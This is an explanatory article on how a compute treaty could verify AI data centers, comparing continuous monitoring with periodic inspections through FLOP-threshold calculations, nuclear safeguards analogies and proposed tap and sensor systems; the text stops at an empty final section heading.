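# Continuous monitoring and periodic inspection of data centers under a compute treaty

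## What a compute treaty would check, and the two ways of checking it

A compute treaty is an agreement between states that limits large-scale use of AI chips, or requires states to declare such use and let others check it. AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. The powerful ones are mostly in data centers, buildings that supply thousands of chips with electricity, cooling and fast links to one another. No compute treaty is in force, but researchers have worked out in some detail what one would have to verify. Much of that work leads to a choice that nuclear inspectors have faced for decades, whether to monitor a site continuously with instruments or people, or to send a team periodically. Most of the practical evidence on that choice comes from nuclear, missile and chemical agreements.

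The *host* is the state whose data centers are checked, together with the operators subject to its law. The *inspectorate* is the national or international body that checks them. A *declared site* is a data center that the host has reported under the treaty, and any other data center is an *undeclared site*.

### Why chips and not models

Nobody can yet check whether AI models are dangerous reliably enough to satisfy a suspicious outsider, though checking the models directly would seem the simplest approach. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, judges current techniques for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for the purpose. It focuses instead on *compute*, the computing power behind the models, for five reasons. First, training a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute, and that amount has roughly doubled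 every six months for a decade. Second, large clusters of chips are physical, so outsiders can observe them more easily than data or algorithms. Third, a state can withhold chips more easily than code, which anyone can copy. Fourth, compute comes in countable units. Fifth, few companies own much of it, and a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

For an inspectorate, the narrow supply chain probably matters most, because it supplies a starting number. If factory and customs records show how many chips went to a country, the host has to account for all of them, and any shortfall in its declaration tells the inspectorate how many chips to look for. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research recommends tracking chips first and data centers second for much the same reason: many data centers never train an AI, and the chip supply chain is easier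 to secure. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the building of more powerful AI.)

The bottleneck may not last. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was building its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind, but chips that a host makes domestically will not appear in foreign sales records.

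Governments worry about what a model can do, and MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for that. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so a limit that looks strict when the treaty is signed becomes looser unless the parties revise it.

### What the host might have to prove

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) identifies unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs as two violations that an inspectorate would need to detect. The host must provide evidence that it has committed neither, and some of its claims are much easier to support than others.

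The easiest thing to check is whether the chips are at their declared locations. MIRI describes international inspectors who would visit data centers, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear weapons treaty, to count chips, examine them for tampering and set up cameras. States could begin this almost immediately with existing technology, but it would be politically difficult because they would have to let the inspectors inside.

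A harder claim is that no training run exceeded a threshold. Treaty proposals usually state such a threshold in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a run is the total number of operations in it:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second that each chip sustains × seconds of running time

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a round figure for illustration. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Wasil and colleagues give 10²⁵ FLOP as the approximate size of the largest runs as of 2024.

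With the formula, an inspector can turn a chip count into a ceiling on how much computing the host could have done in a given period. The count doesn't show what the host used the chips for, because most chips that can run a finished model (called *inference*) can also train a new one. An inspector standing in the corridor could not tell whether ten thousand chips had spent those 29 days answering customers' questions or doing a forbidden training run.

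The inspectorate needs evidence of the work itself. MIRI suggests that data centers could log what their chips do, and auditors could re-run a fraction of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust. It also suggests using instruments to distinguish training from inference by power draw and network traffic, since large-scale training needs very heavy communication between chips. Wasil and colleagues warn that inspections will probably detect unauthorized runs only if the treaty also requires chips that keep activity logs in some form.

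The hardest claim to verify is that only approved work ran. A treaty might license particular training runs, or restrict the data or algorithms that developers use. The Scientific Advisory Board sketches one version, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips confirms the notification before granting access. To prove afterwards that the run matched the notification, the host has to reveal something about the content of the computation, which is what companies and armies guard most closely. Simple instruments do not avoid this problem. The Board points out that even reliable readings from a tamper-detecting power meter cannot prove what the chips were computing.

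Even perfect evidence about every declared site cannot show whether the host has undeclared sites elsewhere. MIRI also warns that monitoring only large data centers gives a cheater a reason to spread one training run across many small ones.

### Watching and visiting

*Continuous monitoring* means observing a site without planned gaps, either with instruments such as cameras and power meters or with inspectors who live nearby and work there every day. *Periodic inspection* means a visit of limited length. The host knows the date of a *scheduled inspection* well ahead. The inspectorate announces a *short-notice inspection* only hours or a few days ahead, at a time the host cannot predict. A *challenge inspection* is a visit that one party requests because it suspects another of a violation, and it can be at any location, declared or not.

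Suppose a declared site has 10,000 chips in one hall, and inspectors count them every three months. The week after a visit, the operator trucks 2,000 of the chips to an undeclared warehouse, runs them there for ten weeks, and returns them to their racks before the next visit. The inspectors count 10,000 chips every time. A camera over the loading dock would have recorded the trucks on both trips.

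Inspections can catch some cheating that cameras miss. A technician could wheel a server into a repair room, out of view, and an hour later wheel back a box of the same shape. The footage would show nothing suspicious, but the box could now hold dummy boards, with the real chips left in the repair room to be smuggled out later. An inspector who opens the case and reads the serial numbers will find the swap in minutes. Inspectors can also talk to the technician. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews with employees, because a determined host could otherwise stop a worker from ever contacting the inspectorate.

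These simple, invented examples show why most designs include both methods. The visitor establishes a fact by hand, and the camera record shows whether it has changed by the next visit. Nuclear inspectors call the result *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken, trustworthy record that verified items and facts have not changed since the last check. While the record is intact, the next team only has to test a sample. If the camera fails for a weekend, the inspectorate can no longer be sure that the old count still holds, and inspectors may have to recount all 10,000 chips.

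### Four measures for comparing them

*Coverage* is the share of possible violations that a method can observe, and it depends on both where and when the method observes. The camera over the dock covers a few square meters all year, while the inspector can cover every room in the building, if the treaty allows it, but only for a few days a year. Neither covers an undeclared site until somebody finds it, which is why Wasil and colleagues also list methods that need no permission from the suspected state, including satellite images, customs records and reports from insiders.

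*Detection speed* is the time between the start of a violation and the inspectorate learning of it. If inspectors visit every three months and the next visit finds any violation that leaves lasting traces, such a violation goes unnoticed for at most three months, and for about six weeks on average if it is equally likely to start on any day. A violation that leaves no traces may never be found. Instruments can cut the delay to minutes, but only if they send their data off site and someone looks at it. A camera that stores its footage on site until the next visit preserves evidence but doesn't speed up detection. How fast detection must be depends on how quickly a forbidden run could finish.

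*Cost* includes the inspectorate's equipment, salaries and travel. It also includes the host's spending on escorts and building changes, and the hours when expensive chips sit idle so that someone can open a rack.

*Intrusiveness* is what the inspectorate could disrupt, or could learn beyond the fact it came to check. The Scientific Advisory Board writes of a "transparency-security tradeoff", which it considers most acute where basic facts, such as a site's location or capacity, could reveal other strategic information. States have long used *managed access*, rules that let inspectors check the relevant fact while the host shields unrelated secrets. Continuous monitoring is not necessarily more intrusive than periodic inspection. A power meter at the edge of the site may reveal less in a year than a trained engineer would learn from an hour's walk through the hall. But a year of power readings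 would show a rival exactly when a laboratory was busy.

### Where things stood in early December 2026

In September 2026, a group of US technology executives convened by President Trump signed a White House accord on AI safety. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation, and *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, calls it a voluntary code. The executives signed on behalf of their companies, so the accord does not provide for one state to check another.

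The United States and China have moved closer on AI, though not on chips. Late in September they agreed to set up a bilateral channel for incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, with the stated purpose of exchanging views on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word except that Washington writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that, before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent gave a more detailed agenda: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and alerting each other to serious incidents. The agenda does not include inspections or limits on compute.

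At the Shenzhen talks, the US and China reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent announced it on television. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains it, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Straits Times also reported that on November 16 the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese firms rent computing power. A government under such controls has an obvious motive to withhold a full list of its chips from the state imposing the controls,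 but a compute treaty would require that list as a first step.

Smaller states and the United Nations have pushed for something wider. In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). He thought it was too late to ask for a pause and argued for institutions that can set safeguards and standards. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year, speaking at a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. Mediafax reported that the summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules. President Macron of France said there that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, a statement of principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI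 Safety Framework*.

Private authors have gone much further than governments, and some have designed complete treaties. In October, more than two dozen academics proposed a ten-year stop on training new frontier models, enforced by making only chips that can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. Nautilus interviewed two of them in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

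Experts disagree about how soon the technical means could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes, even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules for data centers within a few years of serious effort. One of its schemes needs purpose-built verification hardware in the data centers and a separate data center, verified by both sides, to run checks without revealing either side's secrets. The Scientific Advisory Board found a far wider range of expert opinion on verification built into AI hardware. Optimists expect production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it impossible.

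Nobody claims that such hardware is ready today. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a blogger who disclaims expertise, concludes that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the missing tools would let the data centers switch back on. This seems right, because a power meter and occasional visits provide good evidence that a hall is idle but much weaker evidence that a busy hall is doing only what its owner declared.

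## Deciding what must be detected and how soon

What inspectors must detect, and how quickly, determines how often they need to visit a data center and whether visits are enough. A *detection goal* specifies the violation, the time allowed for detecting it and the required probability of doing so. For example, the inspectorate might want a 90% chance of detecting an undeclared training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within two days of its start. Nuclear inspectors have worked with such goals since the 1970s, and much of their method also applies to compute.

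### How nuclear inspectors set their goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It starts from the *significant quantity*, which its *Safeguards Glossary* defines as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture (IAEA, 2022).

*Conversion time* is the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates it pessimistically, assuming that the state has already built every facility, rehearsed the process and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Under those assumptions, converting plutonium metal would take only days. Plutonium in used reactor fuel would take longer because the state must first extract it chemically.

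The conversion time suggests a deadline for the inspectors. In the glossary's 2001 edition, the IAEA called this deadline the *timeliness detection goal* and used it to decide how often to inspect. It allowed longer deadlines in states where it had concluded that no undeclared nuclear material or activities existed.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001 edition) |
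|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), as metal | 8 kg plutonium, 8 kg uranium-233 or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg uranium-235 (or 10 t natural or 20 t depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |
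| Thorium | 20 t | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The last factor is *detection probability*, the chance that inspectors identify a diversion that has happened. To do this, they have to pick a tampered item for testing and then recognize the tampering. If they have a 90% chance of the first and an 80% chance of the second, the detection probability is 72%. The IAEA commonly plans its samples for 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on how much effort it thinks a case deserves.

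An inspectorate also limits false alarms, typically to about 1% per test. At that rate, inspectors who run one test every three months would get a false alarm about once in 25 years, while an instrument that runs a test every hour would produce about 88 a year. An inspectorate that wants fast detection therefore needs tests with a far lower false alarm rate, or a large staff to investigate the alarms.

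The nuclear goals are less scientific than they look in the table. An advisory group proposed the original values in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). Cochran finds the 7–10 days for metal realistic because he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. At that speed, the work could be finished before a one-month detection deadline. A month is also too short for diplomacy, and Cochran doubts that the IAEA's staff could get a report through its Board of Governors to the UN Security Council in time. He adds that tight resources and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals imply.

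### The same calculation for compute

For a compute treaty, the FLOP threshold takes the place of the significant quantity, and the time a host needs to reach it takes the place of conversion time:

time to violation = FLOP threshold ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

*Utilization* is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run sustains. The pessimistic assumption here is that the host already has working code, prepared data and linked chips, as a large AI data center normally does.

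A site with 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second at 40% utilization. Each chip's top speed is close to that of Nvidia's H100, which is 989 trillion operations per second.

| Threshold | Time to reach it | Scheduled visits that are too rare to catch the run | Longest interval that leaves a day to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | Monthly | 4 weeks |
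| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 days | Weekly, or even every three days | Just under 2 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | Daily | None |

The third column is based on a host that knows the schedule and starts the run as soon as the inspectors leave. They can catch that run in progress only if they return before it ends. Random visit dates would make a run riskier for the host but would not guarantee a catch. If it then takes five days to reach a decision and switch off the chips, visits must be no more than 24 days apart to stop a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would finish before the chips were switched off, even if an instrument reported it in the first minute.

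Even visits at these intervals could miss a training run. A host could save the half-trained model the night before a scheduled visit, run ordinary customer work on the chips while the inspectors are in the building, and resume training afterwards. The inspectors would see nothing wrong unless they could also check what the chips had done between visits.

A treaty that aims to stop runs also needs an offense that occurs before a run reaches the limit. On day ten, a run heading for 10²⁶ FLOP has used only about 3.5 × 10²⁵, so the host has not yet broken a treaty that sets the limit at 10²⁶. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, sets two lower thresholds. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and it would require the host to report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance and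 get approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the site. The example site would pass 10²² FLOP in about four minutes, so an unreported run would become a violation almost immediately. The run would reach the 10²⁴ ban in only seven hours, so it makes sense to require permission first and not count on anyone reacting in time.

### Stopping a run, giving warning and proving it later

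Stopping a run in progress is the most demanding of the three aims a treaty might have, and the only one that prevents the forbidden model from existing. The inspectorate has to detect the run and respond before the run ends.

A less demanding aim is to warn the other parties before the host uses the model. Suppose the host trains to 10²⁵ FLOP in three days and then needs 60 days to refine, test and install the result. Monthly visits would be too slow to stop the training but could give the other parties about a month's warning, provided the run left traces that the visitors could find. The other parties could use that time to put pressure on the host, prepare defenses or resume their own training. They couldn't undo the violation, because the host can copy the finished model onto a few drives and nobody could confirm that it had deleted every copy.

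How much warning the parties need depends partly on how close the competitors are. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower, either of whom might break out of the agreement. In the model, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to the time the breakout takes to succeed. In the main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These numbers depend on the model's theoretical assumptions, but a six-month gap is realistic. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

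The third aim is to prove a violation after it has happened. The deadline for this depends on how long the evidence lasts and hardly at all on the length of the run. The IAEA already takes this approach to events that leave temporary traces, calculating the chance of detecting them from how often it checks and how long the traces last. If an operator overwrites its activity logs after 90 days, a host that knows the inspection dates can time a violation so that inspectors who visit every six months find no record of it. One visit a year might be enough if the operator must preserve the logs for years.

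Diverted plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts until someone explains it, but a forbidden training run leaves every chip in its rack, so counting the chips afterward would not reveal it. Proving that the run took place therefore depends on records that someone arranged beforehand to preserve. Because this proof comes after the run, it protects the other parties only if the prospect of exposure deters the host.

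### Why the threshold will not stay put

Eight kilograms of plutonium can do as much damage today as in 1977, though the amount needed for a bomb depends on the designers' skill. Cochran estimates that a 20-kiloton bomb requires 6 kilograms of plutonium from designers with low technical capability and 3 kilograms from those with high capability. But Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it halves in less than eight months, a reduction as large as the difference between Cochran's two groups of designers.

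Algorithmic progress shortens the time that can safely pass between inspections. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP when the treaty is signed, the example site could train it in 29 days. An equally capable model will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later, or 10 days at the same site, and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, or just over three days. Inspections every two weeks would be too infrequent after about eight months, even if the host added no chips. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

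Splitting a run across sites makes it less obvious how many chips to put in the formula. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each together have as much computing power as the example site. An inspectorate that assessed each site separately would calculate that none could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than 19 months, and might settle for yearly visits. But if the host could link the sites without losing speed, it would need only 29 days. Slow connections would lengthen that, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. It is therefore safer to count all the chips that a host could connect.

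The inspectorate should also account for chips outside the declared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes large-scale decentralized computing among the undeclared clusters that an inspectorate has to rule out. The inspectorate can calculate a deadline for detecting these clusters only by estimating how many chips the host might be hiding.

A host could also spread a run thinly over time. Nuclear inspectors call the equivalent *protracted diversion*, the removal of small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. If the example site secretly used a tenth of its computing for a forbidden run and the rest for permitted work, the run would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors use the host's activity logs to check whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, and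 the site has 876 million in a year, so logs that explained 99% of them would still leave enough unexplained for the run.

The hardest problem for the analogy is that *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of training, is no longer the only major source of ability. Developers improve models afterward through *post-training*. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to good results. Generating those attempts is itself inference, so an instrument that separates training from inference may misclassify it. Developers can also get better answers from an unchanged model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which a limit on training doesn't restrict. Scher and Thiergart think agreements may have to shift their focus to post-training or inference.

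### How treaty designers respond

Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which the example site would reach in 42 minutes. They would also let the head of the treaty's technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. This procedure handles rapid technical change better than it handles the politics. Lowering a threshold shortens the time a data center needs to violate it, so a state that votes for a lower threshold may also be voting for more intrusive inspection of its own data centers.

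Their more controversial answer is to slow algorithmic progress by prohibiting some AI research. Another of their rules lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring, and that exemption becomes less safe as algorithms improve. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year for three more years, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks. Inspectors would have to verify the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because power meters and chip counts can't detect new algorithms.

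*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that limits based only on training compute will need continuous adjustment and, eventually, tests of what models can do or produce. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities directly, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing a finished model is too late to stop the training run, but it could still provide a warning before the model is used.

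States could also lengthen the time to violation by having fewer chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place might let a state that abandoned the treaty move quickly. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that supply them. They decided against dismantling to preserve the benefits of current AI, so their inspectors would face deadlines of hours or minutes and, at least initially, would need ongoing physical access to the chips.

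## Choosing what to monitor without interruption

Inspectors who visit every few weeks will probably miss a forbidden run that can finish in hours, so some instruments have to operate continuously. The inspectorate can't monitor everything this way, because each instrument costs money and puts a rival state's device inside a building that holds secrets. Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working draft, proposes one way to divide the work between continuous monitoring and periodic inspection.

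### The layers and their blind spots

Guards and scanners at the doors and loading docks log every person and piece of equipment that enters or leaves. The log helps inspectors confirm the most basic fact in a treaty, that the declared chips are still in the building and nobody has brought in others. A server with eight AI chips is too heavy for one person to carry, so it is much harder to sneak out than a trained model, which fits on a few drives. If the log has a gap, inspectors can still verify the chips with a slow recount, but the recount won't show whether someone left with a drive in their pocket.

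Cameras inside the halls record what people do there, such as which racks they open and which cables they move. They show nothing about the computing, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing beside the machines could not observe it either without special tools. If the cameras fail for a weekend, inspectors have to trace the cables by hand, and they will find nothing if the host has already put the cables back.

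*Network taps* give more direct evidence of what the chips were doing. A tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. In Cankaya's design, it sends the inspectorate only cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic, and the host keeps the content for later checks. Taps on the few fibers that leave the building capture instructions coming in, answers going out and any model that the host exports by wire. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates their cost at less than 0.01% of the data center's. Taps between the racks, or between the chips and their storage, would also capture the datasets that a run reads and the partial results that chips exchange during training. These would cost an estimated 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data center, and they would probably have to sample the traffic because there is so much of it.

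A tap records only the traffic that passes through it. A tap between racks misses traffic that stays inside a rack, and a tap at the boundary is of little use if the host has a second cable out. Even a short outage of the boundary tap could be serious. A training run can work for days on data already in the building, so the only traffic across the boundary that reveals it may be the command to start and the finished model leaving. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 32 seconds to leave over a link of 100 gigabits per second.

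Power meters can show that a site is idle, or set an upper limit on how much computing it did. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so meters on the cooling system provide a check on the power readings. But power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and no published study has measured how often they would raise false alarms. Small runs are also hard to detect in a large site's total. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. The example site's 100,000 chips can draw about 70 megawatts at 700 watts each, so a run like BLOOM's would be roughly 0.2% of the load. A gap in monitoring probably does less harm here than in any other layer. If the data link fails but the meter keeps a running total, as a household meter does, inspectors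 can still learn how much electricity the site used during the gap, though not when it was used.

Radio and sound sensors back up the taps, because a host that could signal through the walls wouldn't need a cable. A transmission during a gap in monitoring would leave nothing for a later visit to find, so the sensors need to run continuously. In Cankaya's system, the inspectorate installs them, but they send out only an alarm, since raw recordings could contain the host's secrets. The sensors will miss very faint signals, and signals can also travel along the power lines, which need filters. Cankaya thinks keeping hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, sending out the 400-billion-parameter model would take about a century. But that rate also carries 125 characters of text per second, so a hidden model could still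 answer questions from outside faster than anyone could read the answers. The draft leaves open how much forbidden work a host could do over such a link.

Perimeter watch, with cameras and ground sensors along the fence, supports the claim that the other layers cover every way in and out. It can't detect a cable that the host buried before monitoring began. After an outage, inspectors can walk the fence line and look for fresh digging, but they won't be able to tell whether someone passed a box over the fence during the outage.

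### What Cankaya would monitor, sample and distrust

Cankaya's draft would monitor four things continuously:

- who enters or leaves, and which devices they touch inside
- suspicious radio or sound emissions
- the cabling of the inspectorate's taps and sensors
- the outside perimeter

All four involve events that can be over in minutes. For example, someone could move a fiber to bypass a tap and later move it back, leaving the hall as it was. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will stop a capable state in the near future, so cameras, sensors or vetted guards would have to watch the equipment.

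Inspectors would check other things occasionally and at random, including the fiber splitters and one-way links that control where data can flow, the seals, the origin of each device, and whether the inspectorate's own sensors work as specified. A tampered part stays tampered until somebody swaps it again, and the cameras should record the swap. Many of these parts are simple enough that an inspection can establish whether they have been tampered with. The most basic splitter is two optical fibers with their glass cores touching. Either side can look at it under a microscope, or take it to a laboratory and cut it up. Inspectors don't need to examine every part, because a state that wants to cheat in secret has to escape detection every time. If 1% of the splitters were bad, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

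However often a side inspected the equipment it relied on, it would not trust processors it did not make or software it neither wrote nor can verify mathematically, because sabotage can be practically invisible. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering only the chemical doping of its silicon, without adding parts or changing the layout. The alteration was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

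Cankaya proposes solving this problem by having each side run the same calculation on its own processors and releasing a result only if their outputs match. More visits or cameras would not solve it.

### A rule for choosing

Most of this division follows from a simple rule: monitor continuously what can change quickly and leaves no trace, and leave to visits what changes slowly or leaves a durable trace. How quick is too quick depends on the schedule of visits. Inspectors can find a violation while it lasts and for as long afterwards as its traces survive, and they also have to find it before the deadline in the detection goal. For scheduled visits, then:

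longest safe interval = the shorter of (duration of the violation + lifetime of its traces) and (time allowed for detection)

If the result is shorter than inspectors can manage, instruments should do the monitoring. The table applies this rule to the example site under a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. For the first three cases, the deadline is when the chips could reach that limit.

| Violation | Duration | Traces afterwards | Longest safe interval | Main method |
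|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host runs 2,000 chips at another site for ten weeks | 10 weeks | None once the chips are back | 2 weeks | Continuous, at the doors |
| The host recables 5,000 chips from separate groups into one cluster for a run | 6 days | None once the cables are back | 6 days | Continuous, by camera |
| The host does a short training run on the whole site | 7 hours | None without records | 7 hours | Continuous, by network tap |
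| The host builds a hidden room for chips | Months or years | Walls and wiring | The weeks between the start of building and the first use | Visits |

To detect chip removal, a team could in principle inspect every two weeks, but it would have to count 100,000 chips each time, and the host would have to stop outgoing trucks as soon as a count showed that chips were missing. Monitoring the doors continuously is easier. Inspectors would then need occasional hand counts only to find removals that the door log didn't record.

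Recabling matters because a treaty could let the host run finished models on small, separate groups of chips. Cankaya suggests putting taps around groups of a few hundred chips, a size that would keep most of the heavy traffic inside each group. A large training run needs many groups to exchange results quickly, so the host would have to connect them with cables that bypass the taps. Inspectors can check the building's fixed cable ducts on a visit, but a camera has to watch the plugs at either end.

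Short training runs are the clearest case for instruments. Inspectors could use preserved records to prove later that a run happened, but only if instruments had recorded it without a gap. In Cankaya's system, the taps record everything as it happens, and auditors later test random samples. Those tests would come too late to stop a seven-hour run, so a treaty that aims to stop runs would need someone to check the records within hours.

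Periodic inspections are well suited to finding a hidden room, because walls take weeks to build and then remain in place. Inspectors can measure the building and compare it with the plans. The room is also harmless until chips arrive, and they have to come through a door or across the perimeter. If the host finished and filled the room before the treaty began, only a very thorough first inspection would find it.

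### Why instruments still need visits

Someone has to install the taps and confirm that no cable bypasses them. Cankaya lists secure installation and the taps' power supply among the open problems.

Instruments also drift. A power meter that reads 1% low would hide the consumption of 1,000 of the example site's chips, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Sensors that send only alarms have a worse problem, because a broken sensor sends nothing, just as a working one does when the host is complying. An inspector has to bring a test transmitter and check that it sets off the alarm.

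Tampering is harder to rule out. Cankaya points out that the host can build a copy of the monitoring system, practice attacks on it in private, and then use only those that work reliably. In the draft, guards and random inspections are expected to be the main defense against someone physically modifying or replacing the equipment. The host also has reason to want such checks, because the inspectorate's sensors could be spying devices. Both sides would therefore examine the sensors.

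### How ready the equipment is

Cameras, door controls and power meters are ordinary products. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power metering as deployable now for coarse detection, but identifying AI training requires more data than a power meter provides. With cooperative operators, classifiers that combine power and network data with readings from the chips have identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against a host that disguises its work. Meters inside the chips could count operations directly, but the paper cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely.

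Boundary taps are probably the most advanced of the newer tools. The German stock exchange already uses 60 devices to tap and timestamp its network traffic in Frankfurt. A treaty version would have to withstand two hostile governments and also remove messages that the host hides in the timing or headers of its traffic. Researchers at Rice University used a programmable switch to build a device for removing such messages. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a hardwired version, which nobody has built yet.

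Taps inside the data center need more development. Engineers still don't know whether they can split the fastest optical links without weakening the signal too much. Taps for copper links, which are common within racks, would require help from component makers and at least a year before manufacturing could start. Cankaya's note on taps recommends starting with a demonstration that covers only inference. Defenses against hidden signals also need work, because manufacturers assemble the best power-line filters mostly by hand and in small numbers.

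In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes the company's view that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements to pace AI development. In tests on a 400-billion-parameter model, generating the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). With that much extra computation, inspectors could demand proofs for a sample of replies but hardly for all of them. A proof about one reply also doesn't show what else the chips did that day, so inspectors would still need the taps and cameras.

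Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government, told Shapira in the interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that he doesn't think the technology is good enough yet to confirm with confidence that China had stopped. The parts are at very different stages, and Cankaya's complete system is still a paper design that hasn't been tested against attackers in a laboratory. The engineering firm Amodo Design, which is developing network taps, wants a publicly visible test of such systems. Its *AI Verification is needed* calls for a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, with authority over the test plan and freedom to publish the failures.

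## Carrying out scheduled and short-notice inspections

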